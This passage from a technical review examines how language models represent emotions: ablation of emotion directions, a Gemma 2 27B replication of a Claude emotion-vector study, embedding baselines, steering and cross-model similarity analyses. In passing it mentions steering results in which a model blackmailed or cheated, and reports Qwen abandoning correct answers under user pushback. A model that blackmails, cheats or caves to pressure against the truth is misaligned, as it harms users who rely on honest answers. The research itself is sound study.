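A large loss of accuracy is ambiguous because a direction rarely carries only one kind of information. The emotion space contains 41–50% of the squared length of the sentiment direction for film reviews and 57–59% for tweets, while random spaces contain about 1% or less. Removing the emotion space may therefore lower accuracy by damaging a general representation of good and bad, even if the model never uses joy or anger as such to judge a tweet. This is why Khan and colleagues say that their results do not establish a "uniquely emotional mechanism".

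Researchers could help separate emotion from sentiment by splitting the emotion space into its overlap with the sentiment direction and the remainder. They could then remove each part separately, matching the sizes of the two changes. If removing the remainder lowered accuracy, the model would be using something about emotions beyond whether they are pleasant. If only removing the overlap lowered accuracy, "emotion direction" would be a misleading name for what the model uses.

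The overlap may also explain why the effects were smaller on film reviews, where the emotion space contains less of the sentiment direction and the emotion probes are less accurate. A reviewer can praise a script without expressing joy. But the comparison is uncertain because the two sets of texts differ in other ways, and the 3B model's accuracy on this sample of reviews was unusually low. The model scored 91.00% on a different sample, and the researchers found no explanation for the difference.

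### Adding emotion scores to the model's own answer

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the emotion scores improve on the model's own judgement. They summarised that judgement as a margin, the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". They trained one classifier on the margin alone and another on the margin and the eight emotion scores. The first can only rescale the margin and move the cut-off between the two answers.

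On tweets, the 0.5B model's own answers were 85.88% accurate, and moving the cut-off did not help. A probe on the emotion scores alone reached 88.66%, and one on the scores and margin together reached 92.14%. The 0.5B model's activations therefore contain sentiment information that its answers do not fully reflect. In the 3B model, moving the cut-off alone raised accuracy from 89.81% to 92.48%, above the emotion probe's 90.70%. Adding the emotion scores raised it to 94.03%.

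The researchers then applied the same classifiers, without retraining, to 20,000 Amazon product reviews.

| Classifier trained on | Model | Model's own answers (%) | Margin only | Margin and emotion scores | Margin and random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.5B | 92.24 | 92.05 | 93.63 | 92.57 |
| Film reviews | 3B | 94.13 | 95.86 | 95.90 | 95.85 |
| Tweets | 0.5B | 92.13 | 92.13 | 92.65 | 92.24 |
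| Tweets | 3B | 94.67 | 95.78 | 95.48 | 95.68 |

The emotion scores helped the 0.5B model in both cases. In the 3B model, they made no clear difference to the classifier trained on film reviews and made the one trained on tweets slightly worse. For the 0.5B model, the gain over the margin alone shrank from 6.26 points on tweets to 0.52 on Amazon reviews, partly because the model made fewer mistakes on the Amazon reviews to begin with, and probably also because the classifier had learned how emotion scores relate to labels specifically in tweets. The high accuracy of the emotion probes on tweets may depend partly on the same patterns.

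## The Claude study repeated on Gemma 2 27B

Khan and colleagues used a version of Anthropic's method with eight emotions and two small models. In September 2026, Adam Hollowell of the University of North Carolina published a closer replication of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 study, with all 171 emotion vectors. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* applies the method to Gemma 2 27B, an open base model from Google with 46 layers and 4,608 numbers per token. The paper examines how the vectors are positioned relative to each other and which texts activate them. Hollowell did not steer the model, so the replication does not test the blackmail and cheating results.

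### The same recipe with new stories

Hollowell kept every choice Anthropic had disclosed, including the list of emotions, the 100 topics, the prompts, the averaging from the 50th token onwards and the clean-up with neutral dialogues. The measurements come from layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic had published neither its code nor its stories, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories, again 12 for each combination of emotion and topic, and 500 new neutral dialogues. Hollowell read 300 of the stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion and that none used the banned word, but nobody else checked these judgements.

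Claude wrote the stories, so the results describe how Gemma represents emotion in Claude's fiction. Using the same writer makes the two models easier to compare, but their results could match because of something in the stories, such as their vocabulary, and not because both models represent emotions in the same way.

By Hollowell's criteria, the replication would have failed if the two main axes had matched human ratings of valence and arousal no better than they matched shuffled ratings, or if they had blended valence with arousal. It would also have failed if named emotions had landed in the wrong quarters of the map these axes form, if the vectors had not grouped into recognisable families, if the arrangement had been unstable in the layers around layer 31, or if it had not reappeared in the scores on new text. Each axis also had to persist when the number of emotions or the layer changed.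 Hollowell set no numerical thresholds in advance, so what counted as stable or recognisable was partly a matter of judgement.

### Nearly the same map

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first axis | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance on the second axis | about 14% | 13.4% |
| First axis and human valence ratings, r | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Second axis and human arousal ratings, r | 0.66 | 0.67 |

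(Anthropic's paper is inconsistent about Claude's variance. One caption gives 26% and 15%, while several figures give 27% and 14%.)

The correlations use the 45 emotions with human ratings from a 1977 study. When Hollowell resampled these emotions, the 95% intervals ran from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Claude's values lie inside both intervals, so Gemma's lower valence correlation could be due to chance. With intervals this wide, the almost identical arousal correlations must also be partly due to chance.

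Gemma 2 27B differs from Claude in its developer, its architecture and its lack of training as an assistant. In an October follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) isolated the effect of assistant training by running the same stories through the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes (2B, 9B and 27B). The 27B instruct model had a valence correlation of 0.77 and an arousal correlation of 0.58. Instruct training raised the valence correlation and lowered the arousal correlation at every size, but each change was smaller than 0.15, which Hollowell had set in advance as the smallest change worth counting.

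Hollowell also sorted Gemma's vectors into ten clusters, as Anthropic had done for Claude. Joy, anger and fear formed recognisable clusters, but other boundaries differed from Claude's. The clustering algorithm starts from random points, so its results vary between runs. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance, separate runs on Gemma matched each other at 0.686 on average. They matched Claude's published clusters almost as closely, at 0.660.

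The test on new text is less informative than it looks. Hollowell scored 831,703 tokens from 723 documents on all 171 vectors and measured which pairs of vectors tended to score high on the same tokens. The results closely matched the vectors' cosine similarities (r = 0.907). But if activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between scores on two vectors would equal their cosine similarity whatever the text was about. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared", for example, have a cosine of 0.987, so their scores would be close on almost any document. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the match was not guaranteed, but part of it comes from the geometry of the vectors rather than the content of the text. Repeating the comparison on text without emotion, such as patents, would show how much.

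### The map before any layer runs

To find out how much of this structure the stories' vocabulary could produce, Hollowell left out the network. The baseline looks up the fixed embedding of every token in the same 205,200 stories, averages the embeddings from the 50th token onwards and then follows the usual steps. Before the clean-up, the vector for emotion e is

vₑ = Σₜ (pₑ(t) − p̄(t)) Eₜ,

where Eₜ is the embedding of token t, pₑ(t) is the average share of the tokens in the stories about e that are t, and p̄(t) is the average of that share over all 171 emotions. Only word frequencies enter the formula. Shuffling all the words after the 49th token of every story would leave the vectors unchanged, although it would turn the stories into nonsense.

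| Measure | Embeddings only | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First axis and valence ratings, r | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second axis and arousal ratings, r | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine, "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine, "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| Cosine, "compassionate" and "empathetic" | 0.954 | 0.965 |

The cosine of 0.960 means that Claude used nearly the same vocabulary to describe afraid characters as scared ones. It does not compare the embeddings of the words "afraid" and "scared", since the prompts had banned each word from its own stories. Across all 14,535 pairs of emotions, the agreement between the similarities from the embeddings and those at layer 31 is 0.88, on a measure that is almost the same as a correlation here.

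In a follow-up, Hollowell found the same contrast in all six Gemma models, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 for valence and at most 0.18 for arousal. Without the clean-up, the valence correlations were about 0.38 in the 27B models but below 0.08 in the smaller ones, probably because general features of the text dominated the smaller models' first axis.

Word counts can identify individual emotions. In the follow-up, Hollowell split the 100 topics in half and matched each emotion's word counts from one half to those from the other. About 88% of the 171 emotions matched themselves, and removing single-word emotion names did not change this. Matching one Gemma model's activations to another's, with the same split of topics, succeeded for 87–92% of emotions.

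### What the layers add

The right comparison for vectors like these is the embedding baseline rather than zero. A gap at layer 31, a cluster of fear vectors or a valence axis could all reflect differences in word frequency that were present before the model combined any words. The relevant evidence is what the layers add to that baseline. The share of variance along the first axis that human valence ratings explain (r²) rises from 23% to 52%, and the share along the second axis that arousal ratings explain rises from 3% to 45%.

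The baseline does not show that Gemma relies on word frequencies at layer 31. In ordinary stories, the vocabulary and the events indicate the same emotion, so a model that interprets the events should produce a similar map. Hollowell did not measure whether the valence axis at layer 31 has the same direction as the valence axis in the embeddings or only correlates with the same ratings. Averaging 1,200 stories per emotion also helps the baseline by making tiny differences in word frequency measurable. On a single short text, the embeddings may be much less informative.

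Texts with the same words but different meanings are more useful here. The Claude study included such a test with its Tylenol prompts, but the Gemma replication did not.

Hollowell also followed the vectors through all 46 layers (numbered 0 to 45). The table gives averages for groups of layers. Up to layer 26, the arousal column gives the size of the correlation without its sign.

| Layers | Agreement with layer 31 | Valence, r | Arousal, r |
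|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 0.465 | 0.229 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 0.476 | 0.245 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 0.685 | 0.272 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 0.735 | 0.646 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 0.648 | 0.646 |

By these measures, the first 22 layers add almost nothing to the embeddings. The arrangement changes in layers 22 to 26, and the vectors become easier to read as words at about the same depth. When Hollowell used each vector to rank the 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, the emotion's own word had a median rank of about 23,700 at layer 22 and 5,400 at layer 23. This is some evidence that the middle layers do something with emotion that goes beyond vocabulary. But the pattern may be specific to this model size, because in the 2B and 9B models the median emotion word already ranked in the top 10,000 after the first layer.

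### Why arousal does not count as replicated

Hollowell's conclusion from the baseline that the network "has to build arousal for itself" is stronger than the evidence supports. The figure of 0.18 shows that the second axis of the embedding vectors is not arousal, but information about arousal could be spread over other axes. Earlier research that Hollowell cites found that static word vectors contain enough information to predict human ratings of emotion words, even though their leading components include valence but not arousal. A fairer test would use regression to predict arousal from several components of the embedding vectors.

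The same problem affects the result at layer 31. The second and third components explain similar shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%, so a small change in the data can swap them or rotate them within the plane they span. The correlation between arousal and the second component can then fall sharply even if the model still represents arousal equally well.

Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, despite the close match (0.67 and 0.66), because refitting the components on only the 45 rated emotions moved arousal off the second axis. The correlation also changed sign with depth, from −0.28 at layer 10 to 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and stayed positive only from layer 27 onwards.

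Much of the apparent growth of arousal between layers 26 and 31 is a shift from the third component to the second. The second component's correlation with arousal rose in magnitude from 0.41 to 0.67, while that of the best combination of the two components rose only from 0.71 to 0.75. If the two components are uncorrelated across the rated emotions, their squared correlations add up to the square of the combined one, so the third component's correlation fell from about √(0.71² − 0.41²) = 0.58 to √(0.75² − 0.67²) = 0.34.

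The stability criterion is stricter than Anthropic's claim, because Sofroniew and colleagues had reported that arousal is spread over both components at some layers of Claude. Gemma shows the same spread. The criterion is still useful, because a researcher who measured only the second component at one layer could easily draw the wrong conclusion. In the smallest base model of the follow-up, Hollowell found that the arousal correlation rose from 0.50 at layer 17 to 0.66 at layer 18, an increase nearly as large as the difference between the 2B and 27B base models.

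### Twenty-seven emotions or 171

An earlier study seemed to contradict the Gemma result. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used labelled Reddit comments to compute vectors for 27 emotions in three instruct models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. They recovered arousal well (r = 0.87) only by training a regression on several components.

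Hollowell repeated the Gemma analysis with random sets of 27 emotions. In two-thirds of the sets, arousal was no longer mainly on the second component, and its median correlation with that component fell from 0.67 to 0.43. The middle half of the correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.65, which includes Llama's 0.54. The correlation changed much less when Hollowell used the ratings that Sun's group had used (0.64) or left out the clean-up (0.62). A regression on several components gave 0.89 for Gemma, close to Llama's 0.87.

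The apparent disagreement therefore disappears when both analyses use 27 emotions. It was never large, because with so few emotions the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.67 runs from about 0.39 to 0.84. The number of emotions is enough to explain the difference, but it may not be the only cause, since Sun and colleagues also used different texts, took the activation at the last token and subtracted the activation for neutral comments instead of the average across emotions. A longer list of emotions does not always help, either. In the follow-up, Hollowell refitted the components on 161 emotions with one set of human ratings and on 126 with another. Arousal fell on the second component in five of the six Gemma models with the 161 emotions, but in only two with the 126.

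The high correlations from regression also need some caution, because 27 ratings are easy to fit with many components. An ordinary regression on ten components would typically reach a correlation of √(10/26), or about 0.62, even if the ratings were random. Sun and colleagues used ridge regression, which limits this overfitting by penalising large weights but doesn't eliminate it. When they applied their axes to 44,728 single words, the correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends on context, which a single word lacks. That would also fit the weak arousal in Gemma's embeddings.

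### The choice of stories

Arousal correlations also depend on which model wrote the stories. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, both open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, had much higher arousal correlations on Gemma's stories than on Apertus's, so the difference comes from the texts and not from a model's familiarity with its own writing. Valence correlations peaked between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations of reader and writer.

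That experiment used nine stories per emotion in each set, rather than 1,200. The random error in each average was therefore about 11.5 times as large (√(1,200/9)), which may have obscured a weaker axis such as arousal. But both sets were the same size, so size can't explain the difference between them. Gemma 2 27B's correlation of 0.67 was measured on stories written by Claude, and Hollowell lists a test with another writer as an open experiment.

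Even valence can stop correlating with the first component in later layers. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports that in Gemma-4-E4B, on the stories written by Apertus, this correlation fell from 0.79 at layer 13 to almost zero by layer 18. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed little between those layers, so the model probably still represented valence.

### Raw gaps at different depths

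Hollowell also measured the average length of Gemma's activations, which grows enormously with depth.

| Layer | Average length of an activation | 1% of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 940 | 9.4 |
| 12 | 3,300 | 33 |
| 31 | 19,400 | 194 |
| 45 | 42,900 | 429 |

A concept that shifts the activation by 1% of its length would produce a raw gap of 9.4 after the first layer and 429 after the last. The raw gap could therefore grow about 46-fold while the groups overlapped exactly as much as before. The average activation length also doesn't grow steadily, dropping from 29,200 to 25,100 between layers 42 and 43.

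Steering has the same problem. A steering vector of length 100 is about 11% as long as the activation at layer 0 and 0.2% as long at layer 45, so the same strength disturbs the activation much more early in the network.

Choosing the layer with the largest gap would also be a mistake here. The emotion vectors are longest at the final layer, so the raw gaps on the stories used to build them tend to be largest there. But the emotions are arranged differently in the final layers than in layers 27 to 40, where the arrangement is stable. Hollowell re-extracted the last layer of the 27B base model twice and found the same difference both times. Calculating Cohen's d separately at each layer avoids the problem of scale.

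### Where the vectors peak

To test the vectors on text other than Claude's stories, Hollowell ran them over 47,274 documents (25.1 million tokens of web text, books and chat logs) and recorded the token where each vector scored highest. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark or symbol, a space or line break, or a function word such as "the". The share of top tokens unrelated to the vector's emotion may be higher, because Hollowell did not judge whether the other 81 were related to it.

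This tendency is even stronger for random directions. When Hollowell put 200 of them through the same procedure, 66.0% of their peaks over the top passages fell on such tokens, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors. Some tokens evidently have unusual activations that score high on many directions. The emotion vectors do better than chance, but not by enough to make a single peak trustworthy.

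The passages around the peaks usually make more sense than the peak tokens themselves. Numerals were the most common kind of top token, ranking first for 36 vectors. The digit was typically part of a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which the publishers of the chat logs had substituted for people's names. In one passage, NAME_1 "was overjoyed", and the highest score fell on the "1". Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family had their top score on the same digit in the same document. Other results were plain failures, such as a patent for a combustion engine that was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised".

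A vector's highest score can fall in the right passage but on the wrong token. Suppose digits always score 3 points more than words, and an emotional passage adds 2 points to every token. A digit in an emotional passage would then score highest, above the emotional words around it.

| Token | Emotional passage | Neutral passage |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 5 | 3 |
| Word | 2 | 0 |

The highest score is in the emotional passage, but on a digit unrelated to emotion. A threshold of 2.5 would flag digits in neutral text and miss every word in the emotional passage. Averaging the scores over each passage works much better. In ten-token passages with one digit each, the emotional passage averages 2.3 and the neutral one 0.3.

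The digit might still be useful to the model, since other models store the sentiment of a phrase at commas and other tokens that have no sentiment of their own. Researchers could test this by removing the emotion directions only at such tokens and checking whether the model's predictions change.

Top scores can also make similar vectors look more alike than they are. Hollowell listed the top 20 passages for each of 16 vectors related to fear, and the 320 slots contained only 72 distinct peaks. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages, and many of the peaks fell on descriptions of a racing heart. When 16 fear vectors all score high on the same passage, their agreement is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to 16.

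Among the top 20 documents for each emotion, 148 contained the emotion's own word, and the peak fell on that word in nine of them (6.1%). This rate is far above chance, although Hollowell presents it as a sign that the peaks are unreliable. The documents averaged about 1,150 tokens, so if the word occurred once, a randomly chosen token would land on it less than 0.1% of the time. There was also little reason to expect the vectors to peak on the word, because the stories never used the word for their own emotion.

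An attempt to repeat one of Anthropic's tests on Gemma also failed, because some emotion vectors scored high on every prompt. The test uses 12 prompts that each describe a situation without naming the emotion, and the intended emotion did not have the highest score for any of them. When Hollowell subtracted each vector's average over the prompts, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 for all 12. Hollowell chose that correction only after the first test had failed, and so treats the result as a clue for a future experiment.

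## Emotion directions in small models of different families

Hollowell's replication compared one open model with Claude, while two studies from April 2026 compare many smaller models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) tested two ways of computing emotion vectors and steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared how 21 emotions are arranged in twelve models (the base and instruct versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters).

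### Activations that nearly all point the same way

Jeong measured anisotropy, the tendency of activations to point the same way whatever the text, by running 20 neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday.", through each model and averaging the cosine similarities of all pairs of activations. A value near 1 means the activations are almost parallel.

Suppose two sentences have the activations (3, 4) and (4, −3), which have a cosine of 0. If the model adds 20 to the first number of every activation, they become (23, 4) and (24, −3), and the cosine rises to 0.96. The difference between them is still (−1, 7). A model with high anisotropy can therefore still distinguish texts well, and a difference of means cancels the shared part.

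The table gives the anisotropy of the twelve models.

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.830 | 0.848 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.854 | 0.808 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.649 | 0.627 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.532 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.642 | 0.680 |

If all activations have the same length and each is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated individual part, the anisotropy is the shared part's fraction of the squared length. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B has an anisotropy of 0.649, so the individual part has √(1 − 0.649) = 59% of the activation's length. The base version of Gemma 3 1B has an anisotropy of 0.997, so the individual part has only √(1 − 0.997) = 5.5% of the length.

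### A shift of 16 and a shift of 7,591

In the steering study, Jeong scaled each emotion vector to a fixed fraction of the activation's length, 2–3% in the main comparison, and added it at every layer. The table shows how much this changed the activations' scores on the added vector in five base models. It also gives the perplexity of the output under weak steering (0.5%) and strong steering (5%). Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text.

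| Base model | Shift, "calm" | Shift, "happy" | Perplexity, weak to strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 56 | 61 | 30 to 52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 16 | 15 to 1,870 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67 | 136 | 30 to 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 423 | 528 | 79 to 959 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,337 | 7,591 | 40 to 25 |

The shift for "happy" is 474 times larger in Gemma 3 than in Llama, but this does not mean that Gemma 3 represents happiness more strongly, because the shift also depends on the length of the activations. Adding a vector raises the score along its direction by the vector's length. A strength of 2% means adding a vector 2% as long as the activations, so the score rises by 2 when the activations have length 100 and by 200 when they have length 10,000.

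The scale of the activations probably explains much of the variation. Jeong attributes most of it to anisotropy, but anisotropy depends only on angles. Anisotropy does affect how disruptive a push of a given strength is. A push of 2% of the activation's length is about 3% of the individual part in Llama and 36% in Gemma 3.

The size of the raw shift is also a poor guide to the effect on the text. Llama had the smallest shifts, yet its output became incoherent under strong steering. Gemma 3 repeated single words such as "contentment", which lowered its perplexity because repeated words are easy to predict. Qwen switched to Chinese and used words that suited the emotion, such as the word for "invade" when steered toward "hostile".

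All nine models shifted in the expected direction, but this was almost guaranteed because Jeong measured the shift along the same vector that the steering had added. A random vector would probably have passed the same test. The independent evidence comes from an emotion classifier that scored the generated texts and found the expected change in 37 of 40 cases. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a result this good would occur about once in 100 million attempts.

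However, the cases are not fully independent, and some began with strongly emotional text. When Jeong steered GPT-2 from aggression towards calm, the classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041 as the steering strength rose from 1% to 2%. Almost any disturbance might make angry text less angry, and Jeong does not report testing random vectors for comparison. But the probability of joy also rose, from 0.001 to 0.527, which is harder to explain that way.

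### An effect size of −107.5

The same study reports a Cohen's d of −107.5 between two ways of extracting vectors from a single model, the instruct version of SmolLM2 1.7B. This figure does not measure the distance between emotions.

In the generation method, the model wrote ten stories per emotion, and Jeong took the activation halfway through each. In the comprehension method, the model processed three ready-made passages per emotion, and Jeong took the activation at the last token. Jeong then averaged the cosine similarities between the vectors for 20 emotions and treated a lower average as better separation. The average was 0.357 for generation and 0.665 for comprehension.

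To estimate the spread, Jeong recalculated these averages, leaving out one story or passage at a time. The ten estimates for generation averaged 0.337 and the three for comprehension 0.653, both with a standard deviation of 0.003. Dividing the difference between the two averages by 0.003 gives about −105, and rounding can account for the rest.

The standard deviations are tiny because the estimates share most of their data. Any two of the ten generation estimates share eight of their nine stories. The overlap may be greater still, because the stories came from five prompt templates and Jeong states that all generation was deterministic. Unless something else varied, each story occurs twice, so leaving one out still keeps its copy. The jackknife, a standard correction for such overlap, would multiply the standard deviation by nine for the group of ten estimates and by two for the group of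 three, which reduces d to about −16. The reported p-value of 0.007 is the lowest the test can give for groups of these sizes, and the test assumes independent values.

A low average cosine is also weak evidence that the vectors represent emotions. Each generation vector is the average for one emotion minus the same neutral average. If the labels were meaningless and all the averages equally noisy, any two vectors would have a cosine of about 0.5, because the neutral average would supply half of each vector's squared length. The values in the study range from 0.357 to 0.668, so some are below 0.5 and some above.

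The neutral baseline may also explain why the cosine between "happy" and "sad" was never negative, because subtracting it leaves in what emotional texts share. Sofroniew and colleagues removed that shared part by subtracting the average over all emotions. Jeong concludes that Anthropic's method does not scale down to small models, but the neutral baseline was not part of that method.

### Comparing tables of similarities

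Researchers cannot directly compare vectors from models with different numbers of dimensions, such as Llama 3.2 3B (3,072) and Mistral 7B (4,096). They can instead use representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each model, they make a table of how similar the vectors for each pair of concepts are, and then they correlate the tables.

Suppose the cosines between emotion directions in one model are 0.6 for joy and love, 0.3 for fear and anger, and −0.4 for joy and fear. In another model they are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The three pairs have the same order in both models, so the rank correlation between the two sets of cosines is 1, although the values differ and the vectors belong to different spaces.

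In the twelve-model study, Jeong used the comprehension method and subtracted the average over all 21 categories (20 emotions and "neutral"). Each table has 210 pairs of categories.

| Tables compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Instruct models of the five families other than Gemma | 0.74–0.92 |
| Base and instruct versions within each of these families | 0.92–0.99 |
| Gemma 3 1B instruct and the other five instruct models | 0.53–0.63 |
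| Gemma 3 1B base and the other eleven models | 0.17–0.25 |

Jeong counts Llama 3.1 and 3.2 as separate families, and they have the highest correlation of any pair of families, 0.92. This is unsurprising, since Meta made Llama 3.2 3B partly by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. The other nine correlations still average about 0.82.

The obvious correction for anisotropy doesn't change the rank correlation, because subtracting one constant from every entry of a table and dividing by another keeps the entries in the same order. Jeong therefore recommends reporting each model's anisotropy beside the correlations and distrusting comparisons where anisotropy exceeds 0.95.

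Models with similar tables can behave differently. The tables for Qwen and Llama 3.2 correlate at 0.81, but Qwen gave up a correct answer under repeated pushback in eight of ten conversations and Llama 3.2 did so in two of ten. This is not very surprising, because whether guilt is closer to sadness than to anger in a model's table has no obvious bearing on whether the model keeps a correct answer.

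### The same passages for every model

All twelve models processed the same small set of passages. The steering study had three per emotion, and the twelve-model study draws on the same collection. As with Claude's stories in Hollowell's replication, the texts themselves could produce the agreement between the models, for example if the passages for "sad" and "gloomy" both happened to mention rain. As a control, researchers could sort neutral passages into 21 groups at random and measure how well the models' tables for those groups correlate.

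*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* compared tables for six emotions from three models, using three sets of stories and four sets of images. The material affected the tables more than the model did. Tables from different models using the same material had a median correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.66 for tables from the same model using different material. In one set of face photographs, disgust was unusually close to happiness. The three models' tables for these photographs correlated with each other at 0.87–0.93, but their median correlation with the same model's tables for the other sets was only 0.04. A high correlation between models can therefore reflect an arrangement of emotions that is peculiar to the stimuli.

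The vectors themselves transfer better to new texts. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, computed emotion vectors from texts written by a language model and used them to decide which of two human-written texts expressed a given emotion. On event descriptions from crowd-enVENT, the vectors identified the correct text 86–97% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the emotion. Vectors computed from crowd-enVENT did about equally well. Each figure comes from the best layer, so all are somewhat inflated.

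In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) tested transfer by comparing each emotion's average activation on synthetic English sentences with its average on eight datasets in English and five other languages, including German plays and Hindi short stories. The cosine similarities averaged 0.84–0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 and Ministral. Anisotropy can inflate such similarities unless researchers first remove the component that all the activations share.

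The distances between emotions carried over less well. The group measured this with stress, roughly the typical error in the distances relative to their size. Stress below 0.2 is conventionally acceptable for two-dimensional maps, but no standard threshold exists for spaces with this many dimensions. Average stress was 0.38 for base Llama, 0.45 for Ministral and 0.67 for base OLMo 2. A vector can therefore point in a similar direction on new texts even when the similarities between emotions change.

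### Instruction training and the outlier

In the twelve-model study, instruction training barely changed the tables of five families, but in Gemma 3 1B the base and instruct tables correlated at only 0.19. Jeong suggests that instruction training reorganises emotion representations only when they are still "immature", but acknowledges that the evidence for this comes from one model.

The base version of Gemma 3 1B is also a doubtful case. Jeong ran the models in 16-bit precision, and this one returned invalid values from about layer 12 of 26 onwards. The measurements come from layer 9, where the values were still valid, but rerunning the model at higher precision would show how much numerical error contributed to its unusual results.

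One proposed sign of maturity, a wide spread of values in the similarity table, is also ambiguous. Jeong says it shows that a model distinguishes emotions well, but the spread is widest in the supposedly immature Gemma base model, with a standard deviation of 0.333, against about 0.1 in the Llama and Mistral models. Cosines between unrelated directions in k dimensions have a standard deviation of about 1/√k, so nine dimensions would give 0.333. Gemma's wide spread may mean only that a few dimensions dominate its vectors.

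The choice of layer is another weakness. Jeong subtracted the average of the 21 emotion vectors from each one, then chose the layer where their average cosine was lowest. After this subtraction the vectors sum to zero, and if they also have equal lengths, their average cosine is always −1/20, however well the emotions separate. The criterion therefore depends on differences in the vectors' lengths. This weakens the evidence from the shift of Gemma's "best" layer from 9 to 15 after instruction training.

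Other results on instruction training are mixed. With the generation method, instruction training lowered the average cosine between emotion vectors from 0.633 to 0.441 in Llama 3.2 3B but barely changed it in Mistral 7B. Part of the drop in Llama may come from the stories, since base models often fail to write a sad story when asked. On ready-made passages, the average fell only from 0.668 to 0.596.

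Reichman and colleagues found higher cosine similarities between synthetic and human-written texts in instruct models than in base models. Stress, a measure of distortion, rose from 0.38 to 0.46 in Llama. It fell from 0.67 to 0.56 in OLMo 2, but other measures of distortion were extreme in about half of the instruct model's layers.

### How agreement falls to 0.02

Jeong also compared tables from the same model under different extraction settings.

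| Tables compared | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and generation, both 16-bit | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Generation with eight settings changed | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Generation, 16-bit and 8-bit | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Comprehension in 16-bit, generation in 8-bit | 0.409 | 0.325 |

The eight settings include the number of prompts and stories, the length of the stories, the token position, the layer and the baseline. Changing them all together left almost no agreement. This is a serious warning for anyone comparing published emotion vectors, but it does not show which setting matters. (The paper's text and one of its figures also define this comparison differently.)

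Noise could explain much of the result. One configuration used several prompts and repeated stories, while the other used one prompt and one randomly sampled story per emotion. If a table built from one story per emotion is mostly noise, it will correlate weakly with any other table. Jeong could check this by repeating each configuration with new stories and correlating the new table with the original. This would measure each table's reliability, which limits how high a correlation to expect between configurations.

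The effect of numerical precision is uncertain for a similar reason. Storing a model's weights as 8-bit integers saves memory but rounds them more coarsely. When the model writes its own stories, a small rounding error can change one word and possibly everything after it. The correlation of 0.215 in Mistral may reflect different stories as well as different representations. Running the same finished stories through the 8-bit and 16-bit versions would separate the two effects. Oddly, Mistral's 16-bit comprehension table matches the 8-bit generation table (0.409) better than the 16-bit one (0.091), which again suggests noise.

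Trained probes are also sensitive to the prompt. Maheswaran and Desarkar trained probes to recognise emotions in tweets from the last token's activation. The table gives the probes' accuracy at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The tweet without an instruction | 52 |
| A short instruction to identify the emotion | 81 |
| A longer version of that instruction | 54 |
| The instruction with solved examples | 78 |

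The longer instruction has the same purpose as the short one and almost the same length as the prompt with examples, so neither length nor purpose alone explains the scores. A probe may detect less emotion at the last token because the model is preparing to output something else there, even if information about the emotion remains at earlier tokens.

### Does size matter?

The studies disagree about model size partly because they measure different things.

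| Study | Measure | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Jeong, steering study | Average cosine between emotion vectors | No consistent change |
| Jeong, twelve-model study | Anisotropy on neutral sentences | Lower |
| Keeman | Loss of AUROC on texts without emotion words | Smaller |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Probe accuracy on dialogues | Higher |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Probe accuracy on tweets | About the same |

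In the steering study, the average cosine was lower for SmolLM2 1.7B than for Mistral 7B (0.357 against 0.442), and lower for Llama 3.2 3B than for Llama 3.1 8B (0.441 against 0.493). Noise can raise or lower this measure, so the lack of a trend is weak evidence of how well the models represent emotion.

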